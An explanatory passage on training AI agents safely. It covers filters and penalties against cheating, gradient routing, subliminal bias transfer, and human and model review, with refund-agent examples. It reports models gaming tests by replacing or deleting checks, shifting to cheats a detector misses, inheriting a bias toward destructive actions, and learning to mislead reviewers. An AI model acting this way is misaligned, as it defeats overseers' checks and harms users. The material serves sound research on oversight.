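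Another experiment compared filters and penalties applied during reinforcement learning. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was given programming problems and could replace the function that tested its answers. With no countermeasure, it learned to cheat 79% of the time. With a perfect detector, a penalty kept cheating at about 0% and a filter kept it at 0.9%. The filter removed runs that succeeded by cheating but, as in the GPT-4o-mini experiment, kept successful runs that also contained the bad behavior. In these runs, the model solved the problem and replaced the test anyway, and it did this more often as training continued.

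With less accurate detectors, four of the filtered models ended up cheating more than 20% of the time, compared with one of the penalised models. But penalties damaged programming skill slightly more than filtering did, because they also punished honest runs that the detector had flagged by mistake.

A penalty can fail if it is only as large as the reward for success. In that experiment, a passing program earned 3.5 points and an honest failure 0.5. The penalty was 3 points, so a cheat that the detector caught also earned 0.5. If the detector catches 90% of cheats, the average cheat earns 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points, which is still better than failing honestly. To make cheating worse than failing, the penalty $p$ has to satisfy

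$$p > \frac{R_{\text{cheat}} - R_{\text{fail}}}{d}$$

where $R_{\text{cheat}}$ is what an undetected cheat earns, $R_{\text{fail}}$ is what an honest failure earns, and $d$ is the share of cheats the detector catches. Here the penalty would have to exceed 3.33 points. If the detector caught only half, it would have to exceed 6, and every false alarm would cost an honest run as much.

The formula also assumes that the detector catches the same share of cheating throughout training. If it reliably misses one kind, the model can switch to that kind, and $d$ falls towards zero.

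### Confining cheating to a removable part

Ward and colleagues tested a detector with this kind of blind spot on the Countdown-Code puzzles. It caught a model replacing the test with one that always passed, but not deleting the check that each number appears only once. With a penalty for detected cheating, Qwen3-8B stopped replacing the test and instead deleted the check in about 26% of its runs. A designer who relied on the detector would have concluded that the model no longer cheated. In six simpler simulations, models trained with either filters or penalties cheated mainly in ways the detector missed.

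Their alternative, called gradient routing, uses the detector to decide which part of the network learns from each run. They added two sets of artificial neurons to the model, one to keep and one to throw away. Runs that the detector flagged could change only the disposable set, while other runs could change both. They also trained the model at intervals with the disposable set switched off, so that the model would still work without that set. After training, they deleted the disposable set.

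Detected cheats kept their full score, so the model gained nothing by switching to undetected ones. In the number puzzles, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of runs while both sets were active. After the researchers deleted the disposable set, all kinds of cheating fell almost to zero, and the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

Ward and colleagues also applied gradient routing to imitation. They trained Qwen3-32B on recorded programming runs, half of which cheated, and labelled only a fifth of the cheating runs. When told to cheat, the model never did, whereas a model trained on perfectly filtered runs cheated about 30% of the time, much like the untrained model. Ignoring instructions isn't always desirable, but here it shows how thoroughly the method suppressed cheating. Without the instruction to cheat, most methods kept cheating below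 about 5%, and gradient routing had no clear advantage.

The method can also discard useful skills if they end up in the disposable set, and it did worse than a penalty on some tasks. Ward and colleagues chose settings where penalties were known to fail and gave their detectors simple blind spots. They trained only one model per method in the imitation experiment. The results are good evidence that an imperfect detector can be used for more than choosing which runs to drop, but they don't show how often ordinary filters fail in practice.

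### Habits that leave no visible trace

Subliminal learning, which researchers described in 2025, is the transfer of a trait through data that seem unrelated to it. In an example from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), one model is told that it is obsessed with cats and then continues lists of numbers. A second model trained only on those numbers sometimes starts to express a love of cats too. Researchers disagree about the cause. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that the second model learns a fixed shift in the first one's internal activity, while the LoRA study attributes the transfer to LoRA, a common way to fine-tune models with less computing power.

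In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) looked for the same effect in agents. They trained a teacher model to prefer deleting things, then recorded 400 of its runs on safe tasks, such as writing reports. They discarded every run that used a destructive tool or contained a word like "remove" or "wipe". A student trained on the rest chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2% for the original model and 6.9% for a student whose teacher preferred reversible actions.

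A language model audited the remaining 1,200 runs and found only one to remove, and the bias did not shrink. The effect varied widely, though, and three students trained in the same way chose destruction first in 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% of cases. Dang and colleagues also point out that the filter itself may have revealed the bias, since it removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's runs and left an unrepresentative sample of tasks. Students still nearly always obeyed when the prompt explicitly forbade deletion.

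Correct answers can carry a bias too. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, trained one copy of a Qwen model to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and another to avoid it. Smaller models then learned from each copy's correct answers to the same science questions. In simulated management decisions, one of these students avoided harm 58.7% of the time after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and 31.0% after learning from the other. Leaving out the roughly 2% of positions where the teachers would have chosen different words narrowed the gap from 27.7 to 19.6 percentage points. The effect was weaker with a Mistral teacher and almost vanished in one of its students.

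The researchers gave all these teachers their biases on purpose, so the results don't mean that every set of clean runs contains a hidden bias. These results matter most to a team that copies runs from another model, or from its own agent under an unusual prompt, as in the GPT-4o-mini experiment.

### Testing a filter

The shop can estimate how many cheats its filter misses by checking a random sample of the runs it kept. To be 95% confident that cheats make up less than 1.2% of the kept runs, it would have to check about 250 and find none. To be equally confident that they make up less than 0.1%, it would have to check about 3,000 and find none. Nobody knows how low the share needs to be, because Khalifa and colleagues did not test any share between zero and 1.2%.

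Researchers can't tell from a sample whether honest runs pass on bad habits. To find out, they could combine the two main experiments, using some models that rarely cheat and some that often do. They would collect runs under an ordinary prompt and under one that encourages cheating, remove every run that contains cheating, and train the models on the rest, with and without the written reasoning. For comparison, they would train other copies on the same number of unfiltered runs. They would measure cheating right after imitation and again after reinforcement learning, and repeat each training several times because single results can vary widely, as those of Dang and colleagues did.

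If cheating rose only when models copied reasoning from the encouraging prompt, the shop could trust a filter that checks results well, as long as it collected runs under its normal prompt or left the reasoning out. If cheating also rose without the reasoning, the shop would have to test the model that produced the runs as well as inspect the runs. If clean runs kept cheating low after imitation but not after reinforcement learning, the shop would still need a penalty or gradient routing during that later training, however good its filter was.

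## What human review can and cannot catch

A filter can remove unrequested refunds only after somebody has decided that the shop doesn't want them. Other unforeseen behaviour needs a decision too. Suppose the refund agent starts emailing the courier on customers' behalf, and its ratings go up. One shop would welcome this, while another would worry about sharing its customers' details. Nobody can tell from the log whether the emails are acceptable, because the rules don't cover couriers and the ratings measure only customer satisfaction. A language model could guess, but the shop is responsible for the result, so people at the shop have to decide whether to allow the emails.

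This is the main argument for human review, in which a person inspects runs, lessons or the updated agent before or after the shop adopts a change. But review works only if that person sees the behaviour, understands it and has time to object.

### Four things to review

A reviewer can examine the score, the runs it selected, the wording of a proposed lesson, or the updated agent's behaviour on test cases. Suppose the shop's software proposes the lesson "offer a refund early" after several runs like run 2, in which a customer asked about a late parcel and got a full refund.

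An employee reviewing the score asks what would lead a customer to give five stars, and realises that free money would. She can do this before the agent has handled any conversations, and fixing the score would also keep the agent from learning similar lessons. But she can't tell from the score alone whether the agent has started giving money away.

If the designer reads the selected runs, she finds that the customer in run 2 only wanted news of the parcel. In other runs the courier had lost the parcel, and an early refund saved the customer a long wait. The lesson therefore combines a good habit with a bad one. But all these runs took place before the agent had the lesson, so she can't tell from them how the agent will apply it.

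The wording has an obvious gap, because it doesn't limit the refund to lost parcels or tell the agent to trace the parcel first. The employee could correct it to "If the courier confirms that a parcel is lost, offer a refund without waiting for the customer to ask." But the original sounds like good customer service, so someone with 30 lessons to read may assume the sensible meaning and approve it. If the shop trains the agent's weights instead, the employee has no written lesson to review.

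For the last kind of review, staff give the agent the same invented customers with and without the lesson. The results might look like this:

| Test case | Without the lesson | With the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| The courier has lost the parcel | Opens a search that takes two weeks | Refunds |
| The parcel is one day late | Gives the new delivery date | Refunds |
| The customer asks how to return shoes | Explains how | Refunds before the shoes come back |
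| The customer threatens to sue over a delay | Passes the conversation to staff | Offers a refund |

The first change is an improvement and the next two are giveaways. In the last case, the agent has stopped following the rule about legal threats, which a reviewer would hardly have predicted from the lesson's wording. Test cases can also expose harm from training the weights. In the GPT-4o-mini experiment, researchers had checked the training runs by hand, but they didn't discover that the trained model cheated more until they tested it. The weakness of test cases is that staff have to think of the right ones.

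### How many runs to read

A busy shop can't read every run, so it has to rely on a sample. If a share $b$ of the selected runs is bad and the reviewer recognises a share $d$ of the bad runs she reads, her chance of noticing at least one in $n$ runs is

$$P = 1 - (1 - bd)^n$$

Suppose 2% of the runs are bad and a reviewer recognises 80% of those she reads. Reading 50 runs gives her a 55% chance of noticing at least one bad run, and reading 200 gives her a 96% chance. If she is tired and recognises only 40%, reading 200 runs gives her an 80% chance, the same as if she had read 100 attentively.

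Finding bad runs in a sample doesn't remove the others from the set. Suppose 200 of the shop's 10,000 selected runs are bad. A reviewer who reads a sample of 200 runs will find about three bad ones. She then has to work out what those three have in common and search the remaining runs for it. Even if she read all 10,000 at her usual accuracy, she would leave about 40 bad runs in the set.

The formula also assumes that she is equally likely to recognise every bad run. If she always spots an unrequested refund but doesn't see an unrequested discount code as a problem, she will miss the codes no matter how many runs she reads.

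The shop can estimate her accuracy by mixing known bad runs into the sample, but 20 are too few for a precise estimate. If she catches 16 of the 20, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%.

Choosing the right runs often helps more than reading more of them. Suppose refunds occur in a tenth of the selected runs, and all the bad runs are among them. One refund run in five is then bad, and reading 20 of these gives the reviewer a 97% chance of noticing a problem. The shop would still need some random sampling, because the next kind of bad run may not involve a refund.

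### An expert who corrects the agent's steps

Reviewers who only accept or reject finished runs don't show the agent how to recover from a mistake. A behavioural clone's first mistake can put it in a situation missing from the expert's recordings. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, analyse a clone that chooses differently from the expert in a share $\epsilon$ of the expert's situations. If each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, the clone's total penalty over $T$ steps can exceed the expert's by as much as $T^2\epsilon$, so doubling the length of the task quadruples the possible excess.

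In an example they cite, a program predicts a sequence one item at a time, using its last prediction as input. With a 1% error rate per step, their formula gives about 1.9 mistakes in 20 steps and 29 in 100. If mistakes didn't lead to further mistakes, the program would make only 0.2 in 20 steps and 1 in 100.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and the agent learns to imitate the recorded runs.
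2. The agent attempts the task, and the software records every situation it reaches.
3. The expert states what the agent should have done in each of those situations.
4. The software adds these answers to all the earlier examples, retrains the agent and returns to step 2.

At the end, the designers keep the version that does best on separate tests. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes step 3 as asking whether the expert agrees with the agent's action and, if not, what the right action was. In run 2, the expert would write "trace the parcel" at the point where the agent issued the refund. The five stars would not affect what the agent learned.

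With enough rounds and examples, one of the resulting policies satisfies

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \leq J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $J$ is the expected cost of a whole run, $\hat{\pi}$ is the trained agent and $\pi^*$ is the expert. The term $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest error rate that any single policy could have achieved across the situations the successive agents reached, and $O(1)$ is a term that doesn't grow with $T$. The number $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of a run if the expert takes over right after it.

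If the expert can always recover within a few steps, $u$ stays small and the damage grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$. When the refund agent asks for a lost receipt a second time, an employee can step in, apologise and look up the order. But nobody can easily recover money the agent has sent to the wrong person. When mistakes are this hard to undo, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than for ordinary cloning. The shop would need a hard limit on such payments, or simulated customers for training.

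Ross and colleagues report that DAgger did better than earlier methods in a racing game, where a person supplied the corrections, and in Super Mario Bros., where a planning program did. A program can supply thousands of corrections, and fatigue doesn't affect them. If the refund agent takes eight steps per conversation, an employee who corrects 200 conversations per round must make 1,600 judgements.

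### A user who confirms every skill

Some systems need much less from people. *EvoAgent* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for people who work in foreign trade. After a session, a separate agent reviews the conversation and may propose a new skill or a change to an old one. No agent can write a skill directly. The software stores the proposal, shows the user every file it would write, and applies the proposal only if the user confirms.

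The procedure prevents several ways of bypassing the user. When she confirms a proposal, the software applies the stored copy, so she gets exactly what she saw. If the skill has changed since the agent made the proposal, the software refuses the update. It also keeps one previous version so that the user can undo a change. In the first open-source release, only the user interface enforced confirmation of new skills.

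This procedure passed all 55 software tests that Zhang and colleagues ran. The tests show that a skill can't change without confirmation, but not whether users notice bad changes. The study's main result, a 28% higher score than GPT-5.2 alone, doesn't measure that either. It comes from an earlier business version, and GPT-5.2 judged the answers itself.

A lesson can also reach the assistant through long-term memory, which the session reviewer may write to without asking the user. For example, "this client likes early refunds" could be saved as a memory even if the user would have rejected it as a skill.

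The software also rates each skill from "Emerging" to "Expert", which should help users judge it. But in the released version, every skill starts with a success rate of 100% that the software never updates automatically, so the rating depends only on how often the agent has used the skill. A skill for offering early refunds would therefore be rated "Expert" if the agent used it often enough.

Who should confirm a change depends on who would be harmed if it were bad. A trader who confirms a bad skill for her own assistant harms mainly herself. If the shop let customers confirm the refund agent's skills, they would have a strong incentive to approve "offer a refund early", which the shop would pay for.

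### Replaying old tasks before adoption

Software can screen proposals before human review or in place of it. *Designer-RSI* (Du, Yan et al., 2026) describes this kind of screening for an agent at Adobe that uses more than 230 tools to produce posters, logos and other designs. The agent improves by adding and revising written skills, while the model's weights stay fixed.

Whenever the system proposes a change, it replays a few old design requests with and without the change. For a revised skill, it picks two requests on which the old version succeeded and two on which it failed. Both versions start from the same document and choose from the same stock images, so neither benefits from easier material. A vision model compares the results twice, in opposite orders, because such judges often favour an image because of its position. The system adopts the change only if the new version wins on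 at least one request and loses on none.

Over five rounds, the system adopted 200 changes and rejected 167. On 200 separate requests, the share of designs that met every requirement rose from 24% without skills to 32% with the final set.

The share of designs that scored at least 0.3 for completeness fell from 96% to 90% in the fourth round, below the 94% achieved without any skills. Du and colleagues explain that the system had tested new skills only on the kind of request that prompted them, and the agent then used them on similar requests where they didn't fit. Each change had passed its own test, so only a test of the whole collection could reveal the problem. Further revisions raised the share to 98% in round five.

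Small samples make such failures likely. If a revision harms one request in ten, a random sample of four will include no harmed requests 66% of the time.

For the shop, the judge is a bigger concern than the sample. A model that judged which version left the customer happier would approve "offer a refund early". Judging by star ratings would give the same result. A replay catches lessons that make the agent worse by the judge's standard, but people still have to set that standard. *Designer-RSI* lets them do this because its skills are readable files and a log keeps the text before and after every proposed change, so product engineers can edit a skill or restore an earlier version.

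### A model as supervisor

A supervising model can inspect far more of an agent's work than a person can. *ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a supervisor to two systems in which language models invent tasks, solve them and train on the results. The supervisor, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, reads the tasks, plans, reasoning and answers, along with statistics on how many answers passed. It points out errors, risks and wasted effort but doesn't supply solutions. The software adds a summary of the supervisor's criticism to the prompts for later rounds.

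To test the models, the researchers used cases from Shao and colleagues in which a misleading record of past scores tempts a model to do harm. The figures are the shares of cases in which each model resisted:

| Original model | Before self-training | After self-training | With a fixed safety prompt | With the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 53.7% | 58.5% | 56.1% | 58.5% |
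| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.1% | 36.6% | 41.5% | 46.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 58.5% | 53.7% | 58.5% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 73.2% | 65.9% | 68.3% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.1% | 29.3% | 39.0% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.0% | 34.1% | 43.9% | 73.2% |

Self-training lowered resistance in five of the six models, and the supervisor restored some or all of it in each of them. Programming and mathematics scores changed little. The test has only about 40 cases, so even the largest gain, from 34.1% to 73.2%, amounts to about 16 of them.

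The supervisor's instructions also gave it a good idea of what to look for. They warn against overcompensating users to please them, with unnecessary freebies as an example, and elsewhere mention an unrequested refund. Some of the test cases tempt the model to give such refunds. *ANCHOR* therefore shows that a model can apply people's judgement throughout training once they have written it down, but it does not show that the model would object to a shortcut nobody had described.

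Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex and one doctoral student who had no part in the work check the quality of the supervisor's comments. The student rated whether the comments were useful and relevant to safety, and whether they avoided giving away answers. Only GPT-5.3-Codex rated whether the comments were correct, so the study includes no human estimate of how often the supervisor was wrong.

One of the study's examples shows why a person should check the automated judge's verdicts. A customer asks how to buy a pair of shoes, and the model's prompt contains a log in which refunds have nearly always earned high ratings. GPT-5, which judged the replies, marked one as unsafe for issuing a refund. In the part of that reply that the paper prints, the customer is told that the shoes are out of stock and offered a 15% discount. The reply may well be bad, but the judge's reason doesn't match it.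 A person who read both would quickly notice the discrepancy.

The researchers also varied how much the supervisor reviewed. In the two models they tested, reviewing 30% to 40% of the material gave nearly the full benefit. This is encouraging for anyone who pays for review, but the supervisor's criticism went into a shared prompt, where one comment could improve many later runs. A reviewer who removes bad runs one at a time does not get that wider effect.

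### How well people review

People can approve bad work because it looks good. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after training on a reward that reflected human preferences. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. Training made the models more convincing, but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems.

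The models are old now, and people with more time might have done better. But the mechanism also applies to a team that trains its agent on reviewers' approval. Reviewers approve lessons that read well, whether or not they are sound, so the agent learns to write lessons that read well. The team can reduce this risk by withholding some reviewers' verdicts from training and using them only to check the agent.

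Current evidence on reviewers' workload comes mainly from software, where a developer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and a colleague normally reviews it before it goes into use. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), He, Agarwal and colleagues followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer. The company reached that goal ten months later, and by then it labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

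The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled. Automated reviewers soon covered more changes than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without commenting.

A reviewer who approves a proposal without comment may still have read it carefully. If 2% of proposals are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of all proposals, and someone who never reads anything approves 100%. To tell the two apart, the company would have to plant bad proposals or examine what happened after approval. In a study by He and colleagues, the share of changes that developers had to reverse or repair stayed flat. Perhaps human comments had been catching few errors, automated reviewers had taken over that work, or the missed errors take longer to surface. Even at a flat rate, doubling the number of changes would roughly double the number of failures.

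The pattern is less clear in public software projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed between 54,000 and 162,000 pull requests per quarter in open-source AI projects. People typically reviewed a smaller share of the AI-written pull requests than of the others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the study weighted the results by contributor, so it may depend more on who submits the changes than on whether AI wrote them. For contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

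Most respondents to the survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reported more pull requests and said that low-effort AI submissions from newcomers added to the pressure. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on interviews with 24 developers who review a lot of code, warns that a heavy review load can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Developers disagree about how to respond. Some insist that a person must remain accountable for every change, while the software company StrongDM instructs its agents that people must not review code.

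Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The design must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, which can make oversight fail. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. A refund agent would probably not count as high-risk. Even where the article applies, warning reviewers about automation bias won't give them more time if their workload doubles.

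### Before adoption or after

An employee can carefully review an agent's lessons before the agent adopts them, because it might draw only ten from 2,000 conversations. Each lesson could affect every later conversation, so rejecting a bad one may save hundreds of customers from the same mistake. Some of those mistakes, such as a careless reply to a legal threat, would be impossible to undo.

The shop can compare the cost of reading a lesson with the loss it might prevent. Let $p$ be the chance that a lesson is bad, $d$ the chance that the reviewer recognises it, $H$ the harm it would do before anyone noticed, and $c$ the cost of the review. Reading it first is worthwhile if

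$$p\,d\,H > c$$

Suppose a bad lesson adds a $30 giveaway to 3% of the shop's 200 daily conversations, and staff notice after five days. The lesson costs the shop $900. If a review costs $10 and catches 80% of bad lessons, reviewing every lesson saves money if more than about one in 70 is bad. A lesson about how to greet customers can do so little harm that the shop might reasonably adopt it without review.

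Reviewers can't foresee some problems, which is a reason to keep monitoring after review. The fourth round of *Designer-RSI* went wrong because new skills affected other requests in ways that would have been hard to predict from any one skill's text. A lesson that is sound when the shop adopts it can also become wrong when the business changes.

Monitoring is of little use unless the shop can reverse a change. In the survey of skill collections, Li treats tracking each skill's origin and restoring earlier versions as a separate stage of managing a collection. A skill's origin matters because, according to one study in the survey, attackers can hide instructions in skill files that the agent trusts. The shop should also record which lessons were in the prompt during each conversation, so it can find the customers a bad lesson affected. The shop can delete one written lesson and keep the others,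 but restoring old weights also discards any good habits the agent has learned since.

Staff can also turn what they notice into new rules. *Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) describes a system that collects users' corrections and has a language model rewrite them as direct instructions. The system links each instruction to the point in a run where it would have prevented the mistake. If an employee objected to the refund in run 2, the agent would receive the instruction "trace the parcel first" when it next faced a late parcel. When users disagree, the agent follows the rule of the person it is working for, then the majority's rule, and applies neither if there is no majority.

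In 71 test scenarios, the agent received corrections about one company and then had to apply them to another. It followed them 95% of the time, compared with 55% when it retrieved passages from old conversations instead. A model did most of the grading, and ordinary code did some. The researchers wrote the corrections themselves, so the result shows that an agent can remember a correction and apply it elsewhere, but not that users will notice what needs correcting.

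The shop can limit the damage from a lesson it isn't sure about by trying it on a few customers first. If the giveaway lesson reached only 5% of conversations, it would cost the shop about $9 a day instead of $180. At ten trial conversations a day, the shop would need about ten days, and about $90, for a 95% chance of seeing even one giveaway. That is much cheaper than adopting the lesson everywhere, provided somebody reads those hundred conversations. A trial this small would probably end before a legal threat arrived, so the shop should read any lesson that might affect how the agent handles legal threats before the agent uses it.
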